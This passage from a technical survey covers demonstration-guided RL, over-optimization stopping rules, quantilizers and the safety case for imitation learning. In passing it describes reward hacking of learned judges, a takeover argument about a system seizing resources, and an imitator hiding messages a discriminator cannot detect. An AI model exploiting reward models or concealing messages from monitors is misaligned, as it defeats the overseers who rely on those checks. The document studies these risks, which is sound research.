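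If the discriminator instead found the best penalty for the current gap at every step, so that w equalled g, the gap would shrink by 10 percent each time. This is possible with Abbeel and Ng's linear rewards, but in practice it isn't possible when the discriminator is a language model. KL penalties, replay buffers and skipped updates can reduce the cycling but aren't guaranteed to prevent it. RARO's rewards oscillated on poetry, and the accuracy of RAL's discriminator on grant abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered.

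The choice of when to stop therefore matters. Cai and colleagues keep the version of the model that does best on validation problems, as do Fanconi and colleagues. For the three tasks with checkable answers, Bou and colleagues report each model's best accuracy on the evaluation set. All of these choices use a measure of quality that the training was supposed to work without. Abbeel and Ng's designer also had to choose among policies, but with a guarantee that at least one was good.

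## Does aiming for the expert's reward score prevent over-optimization?

Demonstrations can also suggest when to stop training against an ordinary reward model, whose score eventually rises without the answers getting better. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score each demonstration with the reward model and train the policy to reach that score instead of the highest one. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), gives a response y to a prompt x the reward

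−(R(x, y) − R(x, y*))²

where R is the reward model's score and y* is the recorded demonstration for that prompt. If the demonstration scores 4, a response that also scores 4 gets 0, one that scores 3 or 5 gets −1, and one that scores 8 gets −16. The reward model's score is the only feature, so the demonstration's wording affects training only through that one number.

### Likelihood, film reviews and summaries

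The first experiment used a reward that is easy to over-optimize. Llama 2 7B had to continue Wikipedia articles, and its reward was the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model gave to the continuation. Human continuations average −1.95, a typical probability of about 14 percent per token. Maximizing the reward raised the model's average to −0.19, or 83 percent per token, which it achieved by repeating sentences from the prompt. A larger Llama model judged 1 percent of these texts to be human-written, compared with 73 percent of the texts that were.

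RCfD reached −1.94, and the judge took 33 percent of its texts to be human-written, up from 20 percent for the original model. The likelihood stayed at the human level well past the 320-token training limit, whereas after SFT it still fell as texts got longer. But slightly more cautious sampling from the original model gave nearly the same results, −1.96 and 33 percent, without any training.

In the second experiment, the model completed positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the score. The judge assessed whether each review was positive and whether it seemed human.

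| Training | Average score | Positive | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Original model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximization, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximization, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Maximization, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

RCfD prevented the collapse that maximization caused without using a KL penalty, but a well-chosen penalty prevented it too. The model with β = 0.1 did at least as well as RCfD on both questions, although its reward score was well above the demonstrations'. The expert's score was therefore a safe stopping point here, but not clearly the best one. Rita and colleagues caution that their judge is sensitive to the wording of its instructions and mainly useful for detecting extreme failures, so differences of a few points mean little. RCfD's advantage is that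 it found a reasonable stopping point without a search over β.

The third experiment was on summarizing Reddit posts, and its demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred. It first used a preference model's score as the only reward, then added length as a second.

| Training | Preference score | Tokens | Good summary | Seems human | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 80% | 41% |
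| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 50% | 74% |
| Maximization, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Maximization, tuned length weight | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 94% | 44% |
| RCfD on score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 96% | 40% |

Maximizing the preference score did no visible harm, so this task reveals little about over-optimization and more about the effect of missing features. With the preference score as its only target, RCfD matched the demonstrations' score almost exactly but wrote summaries more than three times as long. Adding length as a target fixed this. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards came close, but only after a search for the right weight. RCfD instead rescales the two squared differences to a common spread and adds them.

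### The squared difference also penalizes variety

RCfD resembles the feature matching in earlier sections, but its objective is different. For a single prompt, let S be the score of the policy's response and T the score of the expert's. If the two are independent draws, then

E[(S − T)²] = (E[S] − E[T])² + Var(S) + Var(T)

Training can't change Var(T), the variance of the expert's scores. It can reduce the first term by matching the model's average score to the expert's, and the second by making all of the model's responses score the same.

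Suppose the expert's responses to a prompt score 0 or 1 equally often. Half the time, a perfect copy of the expert gets a different score from the expert's, so its expected squared difference is 0.5. A policy that always scores 0.5 has an expected squared difference of 0.25, the lowest possible, although the expert never writes a response with that score. Even a policy that always scores 0.9 does better than the perfect copy, with an expected squared difference of 0.41. If the score measures how positive a film review is, and the expert praises some films and criticizes others after the same opening words, the policy that best meets RCfD's objective writes only lukewarm reviews.

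Matching the mean alone would not have this effect. Its loss, (E[S] − E[T])², is zero for both the perfect copy and the constant 0.5, and 0.16 for the constant 0.9. The rewards for individual responses also differ. If we leave out a term that is the same for every response, RCfD's reward is 2ST − S², while EBFT's reward for a single feature is 2ST − 2Sm, where m is the average score of the other samples. RCfD therefore penalizes a high score even when it is rare, while EBFT does so only to the extent that the model's other responses also score high.

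The variance penalty discourages variety, but it also discourages occasional exploits, which a matched average can hide. A policy might find a trick that scores 10, use it in 5 percent of its responses and score 0 in the rest. Its average would be 0.5, the same as the expert's, but its expected squared difference would be 5, ten times that of the perfect copy.

In the film and summary experiments with one reward, the distribution of RCfD's scores stayed close to that of the demonstrations, with a KL divergence of 0.04. But this measure pools the scores from all prompts, so it can't show whether responses to the same prompt became more alike. The demonstrations were also all positive reviews or preferred summaries, so their scores may have varied little to begin with.

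A developer who wants to keep the expert's variety could match the whole distribution of scores. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri et al., 2026) proposes rewards for matching a target distribution of a categorical attribute across a model's outputs, with the mismatch measured by squared distance, KL divergence or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Scores could be made categorical by sorting them into low, middle and high bands. In the example, the target would then be half low and half high, and a policy that always scored in the middle would not match it at all.

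### Good and bad answers with the same score

When the score is the only feature, Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires the true reward to be a fixed multiple of the score, plus a constant. If that multiple is positive, a higher score always means a better answer on average, so maximizing the score would be safe and more useful than matching the expert's score. Over-optimization happens because this relation doesn't hold, so the theorem applies to RCfD only in cases where RCfD isn't needed.

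What a target does rule out is the region of extreme scores, where exploits are most common. It has no effect on the choice among responses that reach the target. Suppose a correct answer and a confident wrong one both score 0.7, and so does the demonstration. Both get a reward of 0. With a KL penalty, the exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(−(R(x, y) − R(x, y*))²/β)

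so two responses with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the reference model π₀. If 10 percent of the reference model's answers at that score are wrong, 10 percent of the trained model's answers at that score will be wrong as well, even if the expert's almost never are. Without a KL penalty, as in RCfD's experiments, even this limited guarantee disappears, and training may drift toward whichever kind of answer is easier to write.

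The expert's score can also be too high a target for the model. Suppose a small model's unpadded answers never score above 0.6, padding an answer adds 0.2, and the expert's answers score 0.8. The small model can then reach the target only by padding. The score at which optimization should stop depends on how score relates to quality in the model's own answers, which can't be learned from the expert's score.

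### Stopping at a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look directly for the reward score at which true quality peaks, which they call the proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for word overlap with the real reply and another for having the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality and diversity measures as a stand-in for true quality. When they maximized either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks, so the researchers fitted a surface to the results of several runs and took its highest point.

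In their most successful method, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while its average rewards equal the proxy points. Each reward has a weight that rises when the average is too low and falls, below zero if necessary, when it is too high. Khalifa and colleagues solved the same problem with averages chosen by hand. With a single reward and a positive weight w, the solution is the same as for KL-penalized maximization with β = 1/w, so setting a threshold is just a more convenient way to choose β. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this single-reward version, with a language model as the reward model. With several rewards, the thresholds also determine how much weight each reward gets.

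The constrained method reached higher final quality than ordinary PPO and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10 percent made the results worse. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a reward that penalizes squared deviations from the proxy points, which is RCfD's objective with fixed targets. This reward did worse than the constrained method, but it also had fixed weights and no KL term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variance penalty. The comparison does show that how well training works depends on more than having a good target score.

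The theoretical guarantee covers meeting the thresholds, not the quality of the answers. In an idealized problem where the learner adjusts occupancy measures directly, the average of all the policies from training converges to a solution. The final policy may not, and language model training doesn't satisfy the idealized conditions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the final policy under constraints that set minimum scores. A minimum prevents a model from neglecting harmlessness, for example, but doesn't stop it from exploiting the harmlessness score. Finding the thresholds also requires some measurements of true quality.

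### How predictable is the peak?

Recent experiments confirm that the problem persists with more capable judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. During training, a language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over the last 200 of 600 steps. The training judge's score, meanwhile, rose to 72 percent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent.

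Their remedy removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the reward every time. With it, the scientific score ended near 53 percent, which is better than 46 percent but far below the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better, but that requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

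A developer can also use the scaling law from Aouad and colleagues to plan when to stop. The law predicts that going from a thousand preference comparisons to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence worth allowing. It predicts this growth more reliably than the actual amount of divergence to allow, which also depends on how well comparisons on some prompts generalize to others.

No stopping rule suits every reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. In the first case, stopping at any target score gives up some improvement, and in the second, optimizing toward any target above the starting score does harm. Whether matching works better than maximizing will therefore vary, so the fact that PARED outperformed direct maximization on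 Qwen is weak evidence about other models and rewards.

Other remedies change the reward instead of the stopping point. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain and optimizes for the worst case among rewards close to it. This protects against errors within a set distance, but the developer has to choose that distance.

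### Limiting harm with quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a method that limits harm without a target score or a measure of true quality. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent. The base distribution might be what a person would do. For an assistant, a 0.1-quantilizer could take the answers the support agent might give, rank them by the reward model's score, and pick one at random from the top tenth.

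Its guarantee follows from one inequality. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q of a base distribution γ never gives an answer more than 1/q times as often as γ does. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under γ]

If the support agent gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000. This holds even if the reward model ranks every harmful answer at the top, and the developer doesn't need to know what makes an answer harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

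A KL limit gives a much weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from the agent, but another policy with the same divergence could give harmful answers 32 percent of the time. KL averages over all answers, so a policy can stay within the limit while making a few of them thousands of times more common.

Picking the best of n samples from the base distribution has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because a harmful answer can win only if it is among the n samples. But the bound becomes useless when bad answers are common. If a tenth of the base answers are wrong, a 0.1-quantilizer might give only wrong answers. The factor of 1/q also compounds over repeated decisions. Applying a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of three turns in a conversation could make a harmful conversation up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.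 MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that if a generative model replaces real human behaviour as that distribution, the guarantee no longer limits harm relative to what people do. The essay also argues that quantilizing adds little optimization for the number of samples it needs. Choosing from the top tenth applies 3.3 bits of selection and takes about ten samples per answer, while 10 bits would take about a thousand.

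Training a model to behave like a quantilizer would avoid the extra computation that sampling requires, but a participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, said that how to do this is an open problem. A developer could fine-tune a model on the top tenth of the demonstrations by score. If the model imitated them perfectly, the bound would hold relative to the expert. In practice, a low average training loss doesn't ensure that every harmful answer stays within ten times its original probability.

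### Meeting several targets in expectation

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) returns to targets but allows a range of acceptable averages. The user chooses several measurements and a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called the aspiration set. For the support assistant, this set might be an average length between 100 and 140 words and an average politeness between 0.65 and 0.75. If the set contained only the expert's averages, this would be ordinary feature matching.

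The algorithm meets the targets by balancing actions. Suppose the required average politeness is 0.70 and one action leads to 0.80. The agent can take that action half the time if it takes one that leads to 0.60 the other half. After each action, the algorithm stores the value it must achieve from then on and repeats the process. It first computes a few reference policies, one more than the number of measurements, to find out which values are achievable. If some mixture of these policies meets the original target, the algorithm is certain to meet it too.

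Many policies usually satisfy the targets, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make behaviour safer. The agent can favour actions that resemble a trusted default policy, reduce the variance of the totals, or avoid states from which it could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They recommend choosing partly at random among acceptable actions instead of fully optimizing any of these criteria, since a safety measure is also a proxy that an agent could exploit. RCfD has no step for choosing among acceptable policies, so its objective doesn't favour the safer of two answers with equal scores.

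The guarantee requires a finite process that never returns to an earlier state, with known transition probabilities. A language model answering a single prompt satisfies this if answers have a maximum length, because the text only grows. But the amount of computation grows with the number of possible transitions, which is astronomical for text. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the reference policies by reinforcement learning instead, and report promising preliminary results with one measurement. Approximate policies would not give the exact guarantee, however.

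Even an exact guarantee covers only the measurements in the aspiration set. A developer can include the probability of a harmful answer and require it to stay below one in 10,000. This limits harm more directly than a quantilizer's bound does, if a reliable test for harm exists. But the aspiration set doesn't limit harms that nobody thought to measure, while the quantilizer's bound still applies to them.

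## What does an apprentice copy, and can it do better than the expert?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared Abbeel and Ng's method with his own proposal for imitating people in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. In his proposal, a person called Hugh demonstrates a task, an AI system called Arthur learns it, and another AI system called Eva tries to tell Hugh's behaviour from Arthur's. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, Hugh is the expert, Arthur is the reinforcement learning routine, and Eva is the support vector machine that produces each reward. What Abbeel and Ng call a reward is therefore a classifier for behaviour that looks like the expert's.

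Christiano says that the method will never perform better than the expert and will reproduce every "linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstrations. Both follow because policies with equal feature averages have equal value under any weights. The apprentice therefore earns exactly what the expert earns under the true reward weights. The same holds if "ends with an exclamation mark" has a weight of 1 and every other feature has a weight of 0. A policy's value is then how often its answers end that way, so the apprentice uses the exclamation mark as often as the expert does.

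The ceiling applies only to rewards that are linear in the features. Suppose the support agent alternated between evasive and blunt answers, and customers preferred something in between. An assistant that always answered that way would match the agent's average directness and do better. An assistant can also be more accurate than the agent if accuracy is not a feature. The ceiling applies to the mixture of policies that matches the expert as a whole, so an individual policy in the mixture can exceed it.

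### The star and the blocks

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can maximize any weighted sum of the features as well as the expert can. Christiano uses a video game to show what happens when this assumption fails. The learner should play as well as possible without doing anything a person wouldn't, and the score is one of the features. The person sometimes collects a star, but the learner can't learn to do this. The classifier may then label any player who collects a star as human. A learner trained against that rule may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the person.

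How much the learner loses depends on what it can do and how the developer measures the mismatch. Suppose the person collects a star in 90 percent of games and averages 0.8 of the maximum score. If the learner can reach 0.8 but never collect a star, the closest it can get to the person's averages is a score of 0.8 and no stars, so minimizing the distance doesn't lower its score. But suppose it can also collect a star in 40 percent of games if it always chases stars, which lowers its score to 0.2. To get as close as possible to the person's averages, it then chases stars in 69 percent of games and plays for score in the rest, and its average score falls to 0.38.

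A richer discriminator can do more damage. Suppose the person misses the star only in games that end early with a low score. The best discriminator then identifies any high-scoring game without a star as the learner's, but one that ends early might be the person's. A learner that can't collect stars therefore gets more reward for losing early than for playing well.

Christiano describes a similar failure in *Against mimicry*. A person successfully stacks blocks in 95 percent of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks them over in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, including KL divergence and how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. The developer wants slow, successful stacking, which the person never demonstrates.

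Matching a short list of averages can avoid this. If success is the only feature, the robot succeeds 95 percent of the time. If time is also a feature, the result depends on the units used to measure it. If failed attempts also take 3 seconds and time is measured in units of ten seconds, the closest match succeeds in 64 percent of attempts. Measuring time in seconds instead makes the same mismatch in speed count ten times as much, and the closest match then succeeds in only 2 percent.

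jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, proposes matching chosen averages for this reason, since some aspects of human behaviour matter more than others. The post adds that the safety of this approach is unclear, because an AI system that doesn't do a task the way a person would might be doing it dangerously.

### Demonstrations made to be copied

Christiano's remedy is to change the demonstrations. The person studies the classifier, by reading its weights if it is linear or by playing the game and seeing which behavior it labels "human". The person then tries to score as highly as possible while looking like the learner. In the video game, the person would stop collecting stars. In the block-stacking example, the person would stack the blocks slowly, which the robot could copy. The developer then retrains the classifier on the new demonstrations and repeats the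 process.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, another of Christiano's posts, describes when this works. The classifier must recognize success, and the person must understand the classifier well enough to adapt to it. The process gets stuck if the classifier can divide the successful ways of doing the task into "human" ways that the learner can't manage and "machine" ways that the person can't. For example, if a person can only walk and a robot can only crawl, both can move, but they have no way of moving in common. The learner can therefore end up less capable than either was at the start.

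AI tools might help the person demonstrate behaviour that the learner can copy. Christiano suggests that the person could direct an AI-controlled character with commands such as "move to point X", or use gradient descent to find a path that is close to the person's own and fools the classifier. He adds that researchers already adapt implicitly by choosing tasks that current systems can do using methods they can imitate.

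Some evidence suggests that adapting demonstrations to the learner helps. In *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), learners had their own preferences and constraints, such as physical limits, and teachers who took these into account got significantly better results than teachers who ignored them. For language models, Zhang, Gai and colleagues found similar evidence by comparing experts that a student can represent with experts it can't.

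### Beating the expert when the signs are known

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano contrasts two ways of copying. A liberal learner infers the expert's goals and pursues them, perhaps by quite different means. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every preference in a large class, so it has to imitate the expert closely. He notes that intermediate versions could make stronger assumptions about the expert's preferences.

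Syed and Schapire had already developed such a version. They objected that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They assume that the developer knows the sign of every feature's weight, so that more of each feature is never worse, other things being equal. The weights w are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ to maximize its lead over the expert under the worst weights:

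v* = the maximum over ψ of the minimum over w of w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E

The worst weights put everything on the feature where the apprentice's lead over the expert is smallest, so v* is the largest lead the apprentice can have on every feature at once. If the apprentice can do what the expert does, then for any given weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of policies can then do so for all weights, so v* is at least zero.

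Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough rounds and demonstrations, their algorithm returns a mixture with

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weight of each feature by a factor that depends on how well the policy does on it, so the features where the apprentice lags gain relative weight. After repeating this many times, it mixes all the policies in equal shares. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For single-step episodes and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 8,400 rounds for eight features and 34,000 for 4,608.

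Suppose the support agent is correct in 80 percent of answers and averages 0.70 on politeness, and that more of either is better. One available policy averages (0.95, 0.65) and another averages (0.75, 0.95). Each is worse than the agent on one feature, so it would do worse overall if only that feature mattered. But using the first policy 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent gives (0.87, 0.77). This beats the agent by 0.07 on both features, and therefore under any allowed weights. Exact feature matching would require the assistant to give up this improvement.

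Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a simulated highway. The features rewarded speed and penalized collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
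| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Known signs, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Matching copied the bad driver exactly. The known-sign method drove just as well with the bad expert as with no expert, so its good driving came from the signs, not the demonstrations. The fast expert did make the apprentice drive faster than it did without an expert, but the apprentice still had collisions.

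Knowing the signs doesn't solve the problem with the star. When the expert has an ability that the learner lacks, v* can be negative, and the worst-case objective focuses on the learner's weakest feature. In the version where chasing stars succeeds 40 percent of the time, the learner would chase them in 90 percent of games, and its score would fall to 0.26, even lower than with matching.

### Does text have features with known signs?

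A few features of text have clear signs. For example, passing more unit tests is better, and so is giving fewer harmful answers. The signs of length and politeness are less clear, because the right length depends on the question and extra politeness can become fawning. Nobody knows the sign of most network activations.

For a feature with an unknown sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the developer does this for every feature, v* is zero and the apprentice copies the expert. If the developer is unsure only about politeness, v* is still zero, because any gain over the agent on politeness is an equal loss on its negative. The assistant must then match the agent's politeness score of 0.70. It could do so and still answer correctly 92 percent of the time by using the first policy five times out of six. But this scores no higher on the worst-case objective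 than matching the agent's 80 percent accuracy, so the developer would have to add a preference for accuracy. Damani and colleagues' VARL combines the two kinds of target in a similar way.

Relying on known signs also brings back the risk of over-optimization, because the sign has to hold for the measured feature across everything the learner can do. If repeated thanks can fool a politeness judge, the assistant now gains by fooling it in every answer. Maximizing is therefore safest for features that a program can check reliably.

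A lead on average can also hide individual failures. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, argue that people often demonstrate behaviour that is merely acceptable to them, and that an imitator should meet the standard behind each demonstration. They use features where less is better, such as a lunar lander's distance from its landing pad. If the learner's cost is f and the demonstration's is f̃, the penalty for that feature is

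max(0, α(f − f̃) + 1)

With α = 10, the penalty reaches zero only when the learner's cost is at least 0.1 lower than the demonstration's. Suppose three demonstrations have costs of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.50, and the learner's cost is 0.15. The penalties are 1.3, 0 and 0, so only the best demonstration still affects training. Poor demonstrations can therefore stop affecting training without a separate model of the expert's errors.

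Shah and colleagues report that their policies were guaranteed to be acceptable to the demonstrator much more often than those from existing methods, and that they earned competitive true rewards. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies the same kind of penalty to classifiers that must be both accurate and fair. The guarantee still depends on knowing the signs, so for text it has the same limits as Syed and Schapire's.

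### Errors, biases and other models' demonstrations

Suppose the support agent promises an unauthorized refund in 3 percent of answers. If a feature measures this, matching reproduces the 3 percent. Otherwise, the assistant's rate could be zero or 20 percent. A developer who notices the fault can set the target for that feature to zero, much as Khalifa and colleagues chose their gender balance by hand, but faults that nobody notices remain in the target.

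An imitator can avoid some of the experts' errors if different experts make different ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely moves, can make this possible. Suppose 60 of 100 players choose the best move in a position and the other 40 choose various bad ones. A perfect imitator plays the best move 60 percent of the time, but with a temperature near zero it almost always plays that move. The low temperature helps because the imitator no longer matches how often the players chose each move. If 60 of the players made the same mistake instead, the low-temperature imitator would almost always make it too.

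Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising". They also describe "skill selection", in which a model relies on different experts for different questions, and "skill generalization", in which it goes beyond what any of the experts knows. Using simulated experts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass the experts. Data from a single support agent has little of this diversity.

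When another model writes the demonstrations, as GPT-5.1 did for PARED, that model's performance limits the apprentice's, and its tendencies become part of what the apprentice is trained to match. The limit can still be high if all the demonstrations are correct, as they were on the two tasks where RAL slightly outperformed RLVR. But a developer who wants to improve on the strongest available model has no better model to copy.

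### Experts with AI assistants

Christiano argues that imitation can go beyond human level, because the expert can use AI systems while giving demonstrations. The learner imitates a person with assistants, then becomes an assistant for the next round. In his chess example, assistants might evaluate moves or identify key considerations, and the expert would demonstrate those subtasks as well as the moves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) later proposed Iterated Amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

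This process raises the limit on performance only if the expert's improvement in each round exceeds what imitation loses. Suppose an expert with assistants does 20 percent better than the assistants do alone. If copying that expert loses 5 percent, each round multiplies performance by 1.14, and ten rounds nearly quadruple it. If copying loses 20 percent, the factor is 0.96 and performance declines. Christiano considers the main problem with mimicry to be that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the goal in another way. He called it "a big open question" whether this approach could make full use of AI abilities.

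### Is the ceiling good for safety?

The main safety argument for a copycat is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it would not make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano presents this argument before criticizing the idea of a copycat. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, develop it for advanced systems trained to imitate people. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced system should imitate people well.

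Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires deciding what to pay attention to. A part of the system might make these decisions to improve accuracy, and it might seize control of the world to get more resources for doing so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model that fits its experience is therefore one in which its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

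*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* also warns that a flexible model trained to imitate people's decisions might pursue the wrong goals, because people plan and the model would be expected to learn something like a planning process. Cohen and Hutter's argument implies that this is less likely for a very accurate imitator, but doesn't establish how accurate it has to be. The robot that can't stack blocks quickly shows that an imperfect imitator can behave very differently from the person it imitates. Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee a real system will only do what the user would do, and that strictly requiring this would rule out useful behaviour such as stacking blocks slowly.

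A discriminator can enforce the ceiling only for differences that it can detect. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, another post on Arbital, describes an imitator that hides messages in photos of cat drawings. People don't hide messages in their photos, but the discriminator can't detect the difference. According to the post, likelihood training avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell when the imitator is failing in absolute terms. A discriminator, by contrast, can check the solution to a Sudoku puzzle and detect the failure if people always solve the puzzle and the imitator can't.

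Feature matching with a short list provides much less of this protection. An assistant whose replies match the agent's in average length and politeness could be far better than the agent at persuading customers to reveal their passwords. Matching limits the reward the assistant earns from the listed features, not its abilities. The safety argument for imitation therefore applies mainly to methods that copy nearly all of the expert's behaviour. Those methods also copy the most quirks, and their performance degrades most when the learner is less capable than the expert.

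A ceiling also gives developers a reason to use something other than imitation. In the 2016 post *How common is imitation?*, Christiano writes that the difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working, not that it will become dangerous, and that developers would then replace or supplement it. If they replace it with reward maximization, they lose the protection of the original ceiling.
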